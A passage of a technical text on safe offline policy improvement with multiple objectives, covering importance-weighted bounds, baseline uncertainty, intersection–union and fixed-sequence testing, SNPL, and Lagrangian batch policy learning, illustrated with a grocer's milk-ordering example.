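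Suppose the grocer buys from a local dairy with probability 0.2 and from a wholesaler with probability 0.8. The candidate has probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so each local evening has a weight of 3 and each wholesale evening a weight of 0.5. The choice has no effect on later days. She has 400 held-out evenings. On the 80 local ones she made an average profit of 120 euros and 1.5 litres went sour. On the 320 wholesale ones the averages were 100 euros and 2 litres. Within each group, the standard deviations are 30 euros and 1 litre. The candidate's estimated profit is

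$$\frac{80 \times 3 \times 120 + 320 \times 0.5 \times 100}{400} = 112 \text{ euros}.$$

With δ = 0.1, each objective gets 5 percent, and Student's t-test gives the margins in the table.

| | Profit per evening (€) | Spoiled milk per evening (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, average in the records | 104 | 1.90 |
| Candidate, weighted estimate | 112 | 1.70 |
| Margin of error | 10.8 | 0.16 |
| Bound for the candidate | at least 101.2 | at most 1.86 |
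| Result | fails | passes |

The grocer keeps the baseline, although the candidate looks better on both objectives. If the averages and the spread stayed the same, the candidate would need about 730 held-out evenings to pass.

### Exact and approximate margins

The t-test uses the margin

$$\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\; t_{1-\delta/d,\,n-1},$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n weighted returns and t a percentile of Student's distribution. It is approximate because it treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The *empirical Bernstein* inequality of Maurer and Pontil needs no such assumption. For n independent observations between 0 and b, with sample variance V, its margin at failure probability δ′ is

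$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta')}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta')}{3(n-1)}.$$

This margin is valid at any sample size, but wide. If the grocer's profit is always between 0 and 200 euros, the largest weighted profit is b = 600 and the margin is 30.7 euros instead of 10.8. The candidate would then need about 3,100 evenings of data to pass the profit test.

With longer trajectories, b can become enormous. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compared four exact bounds using 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps from a standard problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill. The returns lay between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

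| Method | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed value instead of b) | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with capped returns | 0.154 |

The best cap was around 100. A lower cap discards too much of the return, and a higher one widens the margin. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a separate 5% of the data, because the bound is valid only if the cap does not depend on the data it is applied to.

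Satija and colleagues tried both the capped bound and the t-test, but used the t-test in all their experiments because the capped bound gave very conservative policies. They admit that the t-test's normality assumption is "technically false" and that the failure rate could in theory exceed δ, but they consider this unlikely in practice. The capped bound may have been so conservative partly because they set the cap to 0.5, whereas Thomas and colleagues never set it below 1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a cap of 0.5 keeps every lower bound below 0.5, so no policy could pass against a baseline with a return above 0.5.

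Some evidence supports using the t-test. On the car problem, Thomas and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5 percent, and every bound they tried, including the t-test, kept it below 0.6 percent. With the capped bound, they could improve the policy using 900 trajectories, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate.

Exact bounds have also improved since then, at least for one-off decisions. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) gives guarantees that need no upper limit on the weights. The bounds in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) hold at all sample sizes at once, so the grocer could repeat the test every evening without raising the failure probability.

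### Uncertainty about the baseline

H-OPT compares a lower bound on the candidate's return with μ_k, the baseline's average return in the records, which may differ from the baseline's true return. Suppose the baseline's true return is 0.60 but its average in the records is 0.58. A candidate with a true return of 0.59 might get a lower bound of 0.585. This bound is correct and above 0.58, so the candidate passes even though it is worse than the baseline. Satija and colleagues do not count this as an error in their proof, because they only check whether the candidate's true return is below μ_k.

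The 2015 HCPI experiments have the same gap, since they set the required return to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) criticise HCPI in *CSPI-MT* for ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate. The Seldonian framework avoids the problem by defining the constraint as a difference between two expected values.

The size of the problem depends on where μ_k comes from. If it came from separate records and had the same standard error as the candidate's estimate, a candidate barely worse than the baseline would pass about 12 percent of the time instead of 5. If both estimates come from the same evenings, they share some of the same random error. In the dairy example, the error rate would then be about 4 percent for each objective, so the test would still be safe, though the proof does not establish this.

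One remedy is to require the candidate's lower bound to exceed an *upper* bound on the baseline. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) does this and proves an error probability of at most 2δ. But in the dairy example, the candidate's lower bound would have to exceed about 106.6 euros instead of 104.

It is usually better to bound the difference directly. If the baseline produced the records, each evening i with weight w_i and reward R_i gives one estimate of the difference:

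$$D_i = (w_i - 1)\,R_i.$$

The average of these values estimates the candidate's return minus the baseline's, and the candidate passes if the lower bound on that difference is at least zero. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, show that the estimated difference has a smaller variance than the estimate of the candidate's return whenever the variance of the baseline's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates.

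In the dairy example this alone helps only a little. The margin for profit falls from 10.8 to 9.9 euros, and the estimated gain is only 8. Most of the remaining noise comes from the number of local evenings that happen to be among the 400, since each one enters the sum with its whole profit. Jeunen and Ustimenko therefore subtract a constant β from every reward:

$$D_i = (w_i - 1)(R_i - \beta).$$

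The weights have an expected value of 1, so a constant β does not change the expected result. The best values of β here are about 116 euros for profit and 1.6 litres for waste, which the grocer could estimate from her training data. With these values, the margins fall to 2.5 euros and 0.08 litres. The candidate now passes both tests on the same 400 evenings, earning at least 5.5 euros more per evening and wasting at least 0.12 litres less.

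Jeunen and Ustimenko repeated their comparisons 1,000 times on simulated recommendation tasks. Bounding the difference between the policies directly gave the narrowest confidence intervals and detected true differences most often. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) also bounds the difference directly. In its example, 657 old records were enough to show that a new policy was better, with an error probability of 1 percent. A live trial would have needed 440 observations, but 220 of them would have come from using the untested policy.

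The t-test for a difference can also be unreliable. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) notes that the normal approximation requires the two policies not to be too close. If the candidate differed from the baseline only on the eve of public holidays, every other evening would contribute exactly zero, and the test would depend on a few records.

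The *doubly robust* estimator, which Satija and colleagues use in H-OPT, extends the idea behind β. It uses a model to predict the return for each state and action, and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided that the baseline's probabilities are right and the model comes from other data. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), this estimator led to much larger improvements on the car problem than plain importance sampling, mainly because policies very different from the baseline could not pass the test with plain importance sampling.

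### Costs that rarely show up in the records

Importance-weighted returns have a long upper tail, with mostly small values and a few huge ones. A typical sample contains too few of the huge values, so the estimate is usually too low. This makes the t-test conservative for a reward but unsafe for a cost.

Suppose the grocer tests the dairy policy on whole weeks, and the candidate wastes very slightly more milk than the baseline, whose waste is the same every week. About 42 percent of the candidate's expected waste comes from weeks with five or more local evenings. Such weeks are common under the candidate but make up only 0.5 percent of the baseline's weeks, so 63 percent of 100-week datasets contain none. The t-test would approve the candidate in about 45 percent of datasets instead of 5 percent. If the same numbers were rewards, the test would almost never overstate the candidate's return.

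Actions that the baseline never takes cause a similar problem. If the candidate sometimes buys from a third dairy absent from the records, importance sampling counts the waste from that dairy as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound remains valid when actions are missing, as long as returns are never negative.

The grocer can fix both problems by measuring how much milk she saves compared with the worst possible evening. That quantity is never negative, so missing or rare events make the candidate look worse rather than better. The original HCPI already does this by rescaling every return to between 0 and 1. Subtracting β also helps with rare weeks, because the weights then multiply both positive and negative deviations.

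### Ten tests on the same data

The original HCPI tests only one candidate on the held-out data. It also mixes the learned policy with the baseline, but chooses the proportions by cross-validation within the training data. Thomas and colleagues explain that testing two policies on the same data can raise the error probability to 2δ. H-OPT tests ten policies, as did an earlier single-objective version by Laroche and colleagues.

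The proof by Satija and colleagues sums the failure probabilities across objectives but not across mixtures. With δ = 0.1 and ten mixtures, the worst-case sum is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Dividing each objective's share of δ by ten would correct this, but with two objectives it would make the margins about 57 percent wider.

The actual error rate is probably much closer to δ, because the mixtures resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together. For one-off decisions, a t-test on the difference even gives the same result for all of them. The weight of a mixture satisfies

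$$w_\alpha - 1 = (1-\alpha)(w - 1),$$

so the estimated gain and its margin shrink by the same factor. Mixing then cannot turn a failure into a pass.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* generates more varied candidates by changing how readily the learner abstains, and it corrects for the number of candidates it tests. In its simulations of one-off decisions, when there were 1,000 records or more, this method found improvements more often than two versions of HCPI. With 500 or fewer, a method that simply tested the policy with the highest estimated return did better.

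### No Markov model, but a short horizon

The held-out test requires independent trajectories and the probability with which the baseline chose each recorded action. Unlike baseline bootstrapping, it does not require a Markov model. It works even when states never repeat or the organisation observes only part of what matters, as long as both policies choose actions from recorded information. The number of states does not affect its margins.

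Its main weakness is still the variance of the weights over long trajectories. Mixing with the baseline slows the growth of this variance, as the figures for the dairy example show.

| Share of the candidate in the mixture | 1 evening | 7 evenings | 30 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 127 | 1.07 billion |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 3.8 | 807 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Over a week, giving the candidate only a 10 percent share of a mixture cuts the grocer's gain to a tenth but divides the standard deviation of the weights by 42. The mixture can therefore pass a test that the candidate alone would fail. The grid episodes of Satija and colleagues lasted up to 200 steps, which may be one reason H-OPT improved on the baseline less than S-OPT did with the same data.

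## Dividing the failure probability among objectives and candidate policies

H-OPT tests each of its d objectives with a share δ/d of the failure probability. The probability that any of the tests goes wrong is at most d × δ/d = δ by the union bound, which Satija and colleagues use in their proof. This holds however the errors are related, so the grocer doesn't have to know whether evenings with unusual takings also tend to have unusual waste. But smaller shares mean wider margins. With δ = 0.1 and the normal approximation, the margin is 1.28 standard errors for one objective, 1.64 for two and 2.33 for ten. Ten objectives therefore need 3.3 times as many records as one to keep the margin the same width.

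For a single candidate policy, this is stricter than necessary.

### One candidate that must pass every test

Suppose the grocer settles on one candidate before she looks at the held-out evenings. She tests takings and waste at the full 10 percent each, and adopts the candidate only if it passes both tests. This is a mistake only if the candidate is really worse on some objective k. Such a candidate has to pass test k along with all the others, so

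$$\Pr(\text{adopted}) = \Pr(\text{passes every test}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{passes test } k) \;\le\; \delta.$$

She doesn't need to know which objective k is. If the candidate is worse on both objectives, both tests have to go wrong, which is no more likely than one going wrong.

In the dairy example with 400 held-out evenings, testing at 10 percent instead of 5 lowers the margin for profit from 10.8 euros to 8.4. The estimated gain of 8 euros is still slightly below the margin, but the candidate would need about 440 evenings to pass instead of 730.

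Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. Purdue University's *Hypothesis Testing* defines it as a test in which the hypothesis to refute is a union (here, that the policy is worse on takings or on waste) and the results that refute it form an intersection (here, passing on both takings and waste).

Berger proved the result in a 1980 technical report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, which *Technometrics* published in 1982. He thought the test was too simple to be new, but could not find it in the literature. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. Some of the tests measure an average, such as a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, while others count how many samples pass. The theorem requires only a separate test for each standard, which is easy to construct, so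 there is no need for a realistic joint model of all nine, which would be very hard to build.

The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same rule to *co-primary endpoints*, which are outcomes that must all show an effect for a drug to count as effective. Each endpoint is tested at the full error rate, usually 2.5 percent one-sided, and the agency does not allow a higher rate to compensate for the difficulty of showing an effect on all of them.

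Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, object that this can be far too strict. If a drug has no effect on either of two endpoints and the tests are independent, it passes both at the 2.5 percent level with probability 0.025² = 0.000625. Testing each endpoint at √0.025, or about 15.8 percent, would raise this probability to 2.5 percent and let more good drugs pass. They add that the right level depends on how the tests are related.

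But the calculation assumes the drug fails on both endpoints. A drug that works very well on one and not at all on the other would pass almost 15.8 percent of the time. Berger proved that the error rate of the intersection–union test comes closest to its limit in this kind of case, where a product narrowly misses one standard and easily meets the others. An optimiser that maximises takings will tend to produce policies like this, with a large gain in takings and slightly too much waste. So relaxing the levels for the joint guarantee would be unwise.

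Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use the same argument to choose settings for trained models, such as the confidence a model needs before it gives an answer. They calculate a *p-value* for each kind of error. If a setting breaks the limit on that error, the p-value is at or below any level u with probability at most u. A setting passes if all its p-values are at most δ. They tried this on an image classifier with limits on two error rates and δ = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one version of the method broke a limit about 10 percent of the time, so testing each error at the full δ was safe and no stricter than necessary.

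### Reported bounds and repeated attempts

The argument applies to the decision to adopt a policy, but not to every statement the grocer might make about it. Suppose she wants to tell her bank that the new policy earns at least 5.5 euros more per evening *and* wastes at least 0.12 litres less. This statement is true only if both bounds are right, so she has to divide δ between them, even if the policy is better on both objectives.

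The requirement that the candidate pass *every* test also matters. The FDA describes the opposite case, in which success on any one endpoint is enough. If the endpoints are independent and each has a 2.5 percent error rate, a useless drug then has about a 5 percent chance of success with two endpoints, 7 percent with three and 22 percent with ten.

Testing several candidates creates the same problem, because the grocer makes a mistake if any bad candidate passes. If she tests N candidates at level δ each, the union bound on the probability of a mistake is Nδ. She therefore has to divide δ among the candidates, but not again among the objectives.

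This improves the worst case for H-OPT and its ten mixtures. With two objectives and δ = 0.1, each test has a level of 5 percent. A bad mixture is accepted only if it wrongly passes at least one test at that level, so the bound on the probability of accepting any bad mixture is 50 percent across the ten, instead of the 100 percent from also adding over objectives. Lowering the bound to 10 percent requires a level of 1 percent for every test, which makes the margins about 41 percent wider than H-OPT's. With ten or more objectives, H-OPT's shares would already be small enough to cover the ten mixtures, if its margins were exact and the baseline's returns were known.

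### More constraints mean more missed improvements

Adding objectives makes a good policy less likely to pass every test, even if the margins don't widen. If a good policy has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 0.9³ = 73 percent chance of passing all three. The table compares running each test at the 5 percent level with dividing 5 percent equally among the tests, using the same records. It assumes that the good policy passes a test at the 5 percent level 90 percent of the time.

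| Number of objectives | Good policy passes all tests at 5 percent each | Good policy passes all tests with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 81 percent | 69 percent |
| 3 | 73 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 | 59 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 1 percent |

For a fixed candidate, both columns have the same 5 percent limit on the probability of a mistake. With ten objectives, dividing δ unnecessarily would leave the grocer almost no chance of adopting a good policy.

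Tests on the same records are rarely independent. A good policy can pass all three tests up to 90 percent of the time if they tend to pass and fail together, but only 70 percent of the time if their failures never coincide. Law firm Hogan Lovells' summary *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* notes that requiring success on several endpoints may also raise the chance of missing a real benefit.

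More records make a good policy more likely to pass. For a good policy to pass all three independent tests 90 percent of the time, it must pass each one 96.5 percent of the time, which takes about 40 percent more records than a 90 percent pass rate on each. A more sophisticated way of combining the tests probably won't help much. Berger showed that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, no other test with the same error limit accepts good products more often, as long as better measurements can never turn acceptance into rejection.

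Adding a constraint just to be careful can therefore be a mistake. If the baseline wastes a lot of milk, each additional requirement makes the grocer more likely to keep wasting it.

### A stricter level for a graver harm

The objectives don't need equal shares of δ. If the grocer wants valid bounds on takings and waste at the same time, she can use any shares that add up to δ. With δ = 0.1, she could give 0.01 to waste and 0.09 to takings. Compared with 0.05 each, this makes the margin for waste 41 percent wider and the margin for takings 18 percent narrower.

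For a single fixed candidate, the levels of the tests don't have to sum to a fixed total. She can test takings at 10 percent and waste at 0.1 percent, which limits the probability of adopting a policy that increases waste to at most 0.1 percent. In the sharper version of the dairy test, which subtracts a constant from every reward, the estimated saving is 0.20 litres with a standard error of 0.05. The margin at 0.1 percent is about 0.16 litres, so the candidate still passes.

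The worst harms are often the rarest, so the records contain little information about them. Lowering a test's level from 10 percent to 0.1 percent takes about 2.9 times as many records if a good policy is still to pass 90 percent of the time. When a harm is rare, a strict level may mean that no policy ever passes, and the grocer has to decide whether she prefers that to a more lenient level. She must choose the levels before she sees the test results, because otherwise she could relax the level for whichever objective needs it.

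### Why extra objectives are nearly free in an estimated model

S-OPT computes its policy from the same records that its error bounds use, so the policy is not a fixed candidate and the shortcut does not apply. The bounds must hold for all objectives at once, but the number of objectives barely affects them.

The uncertainty about an estimated model has two parts. One concerns transitions, such as how often ordering three crates leaves the cold room empty the next evening. These probabilities are the same whether the grocer counts euros or litres, so a single bound covers every objective. Only the average rewards need separate bounds. Satija and colleagues use these two margins for each state-action pair:

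$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta_P}} \quad\text{for transitions}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,d}{\delta_R}} \quad\text{for rewards}.$$

The failure probabilities δ_P and δ_R add up to δ. The term 2^|S| counts the possible sets of next states, and d appears beside it only as an ordinary factor inside a logarithm. Setting the two margins equal gives

$$\delta_R = \frac{d\,\delta_P}{2^{|S|}}.$$

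With 100 states and 17 objectives, δ_R is about 10⁻²⁹ times δ_P, so the 17 reward functions together use almost none of the failure probability. Matching the share used by the transitions would take around 10³⁰ objectives. By contrast, with Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data, dividing δ = 0.1 among 17 objectives makes each margin 49 percent wider.

But this is mainly because the bound on the transitions is loose. If the user knows that each action has only two possible outcomes, the logarithm for the transitions in the 100-state example falls from 78.3 to 10.4. The logarithm for the rewards is 11.8 with 17 reward functions and δ_R = 0.1, so the number of objectives would then matter.

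Dividing the failure probability among objectives also matters for the repair that Scholl and colleagues proposed, which estimates advantages from recorded returns. Each objective has its own returns and so needs its own bound. With 17 objectives instead of one, the 72 million observations needed per action in the 100-state example would rise to about 95 million. The increase is modest because the number of objectives appears only inside a logarithm that already includes the 400 state-action pairs.

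### Testing candidates in a fixed order

Dividing δ equally among candidates, known as the *Bonferroni correction*, makes each test very strict when there are many candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative, *fixed-sequence testing*. The user orders the candidates before looking at the test data, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The user can then choose any candidate that passed.

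This works because testing stops at the first failure, so the user can adopt a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes. The probability that it passes is at most δ, however many bad candidates come later. The user can then pick any candidate that passed, such as the one with the highest estimated takings, without further correction.

Fixed-sequence testing would suit H-OPT. The grocer could start with the mixture closest to the baseline, which has the least noisy estimate over long trajectories, and move step by step towards the learned policy. She could test both objectives at the full 10 percent for each mixture. This would give narrower margins than H-OPT uses now and close the gap in its proof that comes from testing ten mixtures. The drawback is that the result depends on the order of the tests. If the first mixture fails, she keeps the baseline, even if the fifth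 would have passed.

When no natural order exists, one can be chosen using the data. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) splits the records in two. It uses one part to find the Pareto-optimal candidates and rank them by their largest p-value, smallest first. It then tests them in this order on the other part and chooses the best of those that pass.

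They used this to speed up a language model that classifies text. The model could drop words, stop after an early layer or skip parts of each layer, giving 6,480 combinations of settings. The guarantee limited how much accuracy the faster model could lose compared with the full one, so it was also relative to a baseline. With δ = 0.1, a Bonferroni correction over all combinations would allow each one a failure probability of about 0.0015 percent.

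In the results reported for one of the five tasks, methods that ignored the number of combinations broke the accuracy limit in more than 10 percent of runs, while methods that corrected for it did so in less than 10 percent. Across all five tasks, Pareto Testing found the models that needed the least computation among methods with a guarantee. Ranking all combinations by safety alone led to slower models, because many combinations were about equally accurate but differed in speed.

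In another test, the team also limited the loss of accuracy on the worst-affected category. When the limit on average accuracy was strict, it determined the result, and the other limit was met with a margin. As they loosened it, the limit for the worst category began to determine the result instead. One constraint may therefore cause most of the difficulty for a given candidate, and the loss of power can be smaller than in the table for independent tests.

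### Choosing among thousands of policies

SNPL, Cho and colleagues' method for one-off decisions, is meant for long lists of policies whose effects are small compared with the noise. In this situation, splitting the data often fails because the policy that looks best on one part looks unremarkable on the other, and a Bonferroni correction for the whole list makes the margins too wide. SNPL instead uses all records both to shorten the list and to test the remaining policies.

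SNPL requires records from an experiment in which the probability of each action is known. The aim is to maximize one outcome, the *goal*, without making others, the *guardrails*, worse than the baseline by more than a set tolerance. For each policy and guardrail, SNPL computes a lower confidence bound on the difference from the tolerated value. A policy is acceptable if all its bounds are above zero.

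These bounds must hold jointly for every policy on the short list. The version with a guarantee at any sample size combines an empirical Bernstein inequality with the union bound. The large-sample version uses the *sup-t correction*, which accounts for correlations among the estimates. Two policies that text almost the same customers have almost the same estimation error, so counting them as two separate chances of error makes the bounds wider than necessary.

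The sup-t correction first estimates how the estimates' errors vary together. It then simulates many sets of random errors with this pattern, divides each error by its standard error, and keeps the largest in each set. The common margin, measured in standard errors, is the value that this largest error exceeds in only a fraction δ of the simulations. For 20 estimates and δ = 0.1, the union bound gives a margin of 2.58 standard errors. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the sup-t margin would be about 1.8, and about half as many records would give the same precision as the union bound. If the estimates were independent, the sup-t margin would be 2.56, almost the same as the union bound's.

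Choosing the short list by its bounds would make them invalid, so SNPL adds random noise to the selection:

1. Draw a random threshold around zero.
2. Take the next policy on the full list, find the lowest of its bounds across the guardrails, and add fresh random noise.
3. Put the policy on the short list if the result is above the threshold.
4. Repeat until the short list is full (ten policies in the experiments) or the full list ends.
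5. Recompute the bounds for the short list with a smaller failure probability δ′.
6. Return the policy with the highest estimated goal among those whose bounds are all above zero, or the baseline if there are none.

The noise makes the selection *stable*, meaning that replacing a single record changes the probability of any particular short list by a factor of at most e^s. Researchers developed this idea for privacy, to keep outsiders from learning much about any one person in a database. Here it limits how much the short list can depend on accidental errors in the data. The experiments used s = g/√n with g = 0.1, so with 10,000 records, replacing one could change the probability by at most about 0.1 percent.

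The smaller failure probability in step 5 makes up for the dependence that remains. Imagine that the short list came from a separate dataset of the same kind. The ordinary joint bounds would then be valid, with a failure probability of δ′. A stable selection can't be much worse than this. For any number u between 0 and δ, the real failure probability is at most δ if

$$\delta' = (\delta - u)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{g^2}{2} - g\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/u)}{2}}\right).$$

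The method chooses the u that maximizes δ′. With δ = 0.1 and g = 0.1, δ′ is about 0.081, so the correction is small. With g = 0.5, δ′ would be about 0.035. A larger g reduces the noise in the selection but requires wider margins afterwards.

### The text-message experiment

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a randomised experiment at a large consumer technology company, in which each customer had an equal chance of getting either of two treatments. Customer retention was both the goal and a guardrail, since it was not allowed to fall. The other guardrail was a proportional limit on the cost of sending text messages, which could rise by up to 50 percent. The baseline gave everyone the same treatment.

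The team used almost all of the dataset's roughly 1.2 million observations to build a list of 2,949 candidate policies and kept about 13,000 observations for selection and testing. They drew random samples of different sizes from these 13,000, repeated each setting 300 times, and set the failure probability to 10 percent. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction for the whole list and with three data splits, which used 25, 50 or 75 percent of the data to select one policy and the rest to test it.

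With 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 percent of runs, while no alternative did so in more than 34 percent. SNPL and the Bonferroni correction never returned a policy that broke a guardrail at any sample size tested. The team judged violations using estimates from all 13,000 observations, because the true effects are unknown. For some policies, the estimated distance from a guardrail was less than 1 percent of its standard error, so it is very uncertain whether they actually break it.

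Narrower margins don't fully explain SNPL's advantage. The table shows the main part of the margin at 12,000 observations, calculated from the team's formula.

| Method | Policies tested | Observations used for the test | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNPL | 10 | 12,000 | 0.031 |
| Split, 25 percent for selection | 1 | 9,000 | 0.027 |
| Split, 50 percent for selection | 1 | 6,000 | 0.034 |
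| Split, 75 percent for selection | 1 | 3,000 | 0.048 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2,949 | 12,000 | 0.044 |

One of the splits has a narrower margin than SNPL, but it has only one chance to pass, while SNPL has ten. The split tests the policy with the highest estimated retention among those that seem safe on the selection data, and that policy may be close to a guardrail or may have been selected by luck. The team divided the failure probability between the two guardrails even when testing a single policy, which the intersection–union argument makes unnecessary. Without this division, the splits' margins would be about 11 percent narrower and SNPL's only about 6 percent narrower, so the comparison slightly favors SNPL.

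The noisy selection itself probably contributed very little. The noise in step 2 has an average size of 40B/s, where B is the most that one record can change a bound. With the settings in the experiment, B is at least 8/n, so the average size is at least

$$40 \times \frac{8}{n} \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{0.1} = \frac{3{,}200}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 29 \quad\text{for } n = 12{,}000.$$

All outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so noise of this size hides any difference between policies. Reducing the noise to 0.1 would take about a billion observations. If the team's program follows the published formulas, the short list was close to a random draw, and Cho and colleagues call it "a random subset". In that case, an organisation could do slightly better by choosing ten policies at random before looking at the test data, because it would need no noise and could use the full δ instead of δ′.

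A random draw can work well if the full list is good, as it was here. The team had built the list from more than a million other observations, and its policies lay roughly on the Pareto frontier for retention and cost. SNPL avoids splitting the 13,000 test observations, but the team had already set aside far more data to build the list. A grocer with only 13,000 records in total would have to use some of them to find good candidates.

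Splitting the data had the highest error rate in the experiment, up to 44 percent when the method selected a policy on 75 percent of the data and used approximate large-sample bounds with 500 observations or fewer. That left at most 125 observations for testing the policy, and the normal approximation can be poor with so few. But this is the error rate among runs that returned a new policy, whereas the guarantee covers all runs. A 44 percent rate therefore breaks the 10 percent limit only if the method returned a new policy in more than about 23 percent of runs. With more than 500 observations, the error rate stayed below 10 percent for every split.

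SNPL also loses its advantage when effects are easier to detect. With the approximate bounds and 4,000 observations, the Bonferroni correction already gave larger gains in retention, because it allowed a choice from the whole list. The team then simulated a problem with 1,000 observations and much larger effects relative to the noise. The table shows how often three of the methods returned a new policy in this simulation, where none of the three made an error.

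| Candidate policies | SNPL | Bonferroni correction | Split, 25 percent for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19 percent | 63 percent | 47 percent |
| 1,000 | 23 percent | 54 percent | 51 percent |
| 2,500 | 20 percent | 54 percent | 51 percent |

These candidates were simple cutoff rules rather than policies learned from a large dataset, so ten nearly random ones would often include none that the test could certify. The Bonferroni correction did best with the shortest list, as expected, but it did only nine percentage points worse with 2,500 candidates.

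An organisation should therefore choose its method according to how many candidates it has, how good they are likely to be and how large their effects are compared with the noise. It has to choose before testing, because if it ran all three methods at 10 percent each and kept whichever policy passed, the union bound would limit the failure probability only to 30 percent.

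## Learning under cost limits as a two-player game

A held-out test is useful only if some of the candidates are good, and a learner that ignores costs will rarely produce a good one. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, build fixed cost limits into the learning itself. Their method gives each cost a weight and adjusts the weights until the result keeps within the limits, so the user doesn't have to guess the weights.

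They write the main objective as a cost too. C(π) is a quantity to minimise, such as the grocer's profit with a minus sign, and G(π) is the cost that must not exceed the limit τ. The *Lagrangian* combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(G(\pi) - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost above the limit, and if there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. Le and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy to make L small and the other chooses λ to make L large. The second player benefits from a higher λ when the policy exceeds the limit and a lower λ when the policy stays below it. When neither player can gain by changing their choice, the policy is the best one within the limit.

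### One round of the game

The first player learns a policy for the combined cost c + λg with *fitted Q iteration*. Each record i contains a state, an action, the next state s′, the main cost c and the limited cost g. Starting from an arbitrary function Q₀, the method computes a target for every record,

$$y_i = c_i + \lambda g_i + \gamma \min_a Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a),$$

and fits a new function Q_k to these targets by ordinary regression. Suppose the grocer made 120 euros one evening and wasted one litre, so that c = −1.2 in hundreds of euros and g = 1. If λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the lowest value in the next state is −8, the target is −1.2 + 0.5 − 7.2 = −7.9. After K repetitions, the policy takes the action with the lowest value in each state.

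*Fitted Q evaluation* then estimates C and G for this policy. It works the same way, except that it replaces the minimum with the value of the policy's next action. It runs once for the main cost and once for each limited cost. It doesn't multiply importance weights over a long trajectory, but its accuracy depends on the regression and the data's coverage.

Next, the second player updates the price. With a single limit, the *exponentiated-gradient* rule is

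$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = B\,\frac{\lambda e^{\eta z}}{\lambda e^{\eta z} + (B-\lambda)}, \qquad z = \hat{G}(\pi) - \tau,$$

where B is the highest allowed price and η the learning rate. The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent. This must be a misprint, because it would lower the price whenever the policy breaks the limit.

To decide when to stop, the method averages all the policies and all the Lagrange multipliers so far. It calculates the highest L that any allowed multipliers give for the average policy, and the lowest L that a newly learned policy achieves with the average multipliers. The method stops once the difference, called the *duality gap*, is at most a tolerance ω.

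### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose the grocer can place large orders, which earn 200 euros and waste 4 litres per evening, or small orders, which earn 100 euros and waste nothing. Her choice doesn't affect later days, and the waste limit is τ = 2 litres. The table uses B = 1 and η = 0.6, with money in hundreds of euros.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price λ | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Combined cost of large orders | −2 + 4 × 0.50 = 0.00 | −2 + 4 × 0.23 ≈ −1.07 |
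| Combined cost of small orders | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Learned policy | small orders | large orders |
| Waste minus limit, z | −2 | +2 |
| Next price | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average policy so far | 100 euros, 0 litres | 150 euros, 2 litres |
| Highest L against the average policy | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Lowest L against the average price | −2.00 | −1.73 |
| Duality gap | 1.00 | 0.23 |

With the misprinted sign, the price would rise after round 1 and the grocer would order small amounts forever.

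The average policy after two rounds is already the best one within the limit, but the average price is 0.37 instead of 0.25, the price at which both orders have the same combined cost. With this learning rate, the price jumps between 0.50 and 0.23, and the gap never falls below 0.23. With η = 0.1, the gap drops below 0.1 after 41 rounds. The convergence theorem of Le and colleagues guarantees a gap of 0.1 here only after about 17,700 rounds, with a much smaller learning rate.

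### Why the answer is a mixture

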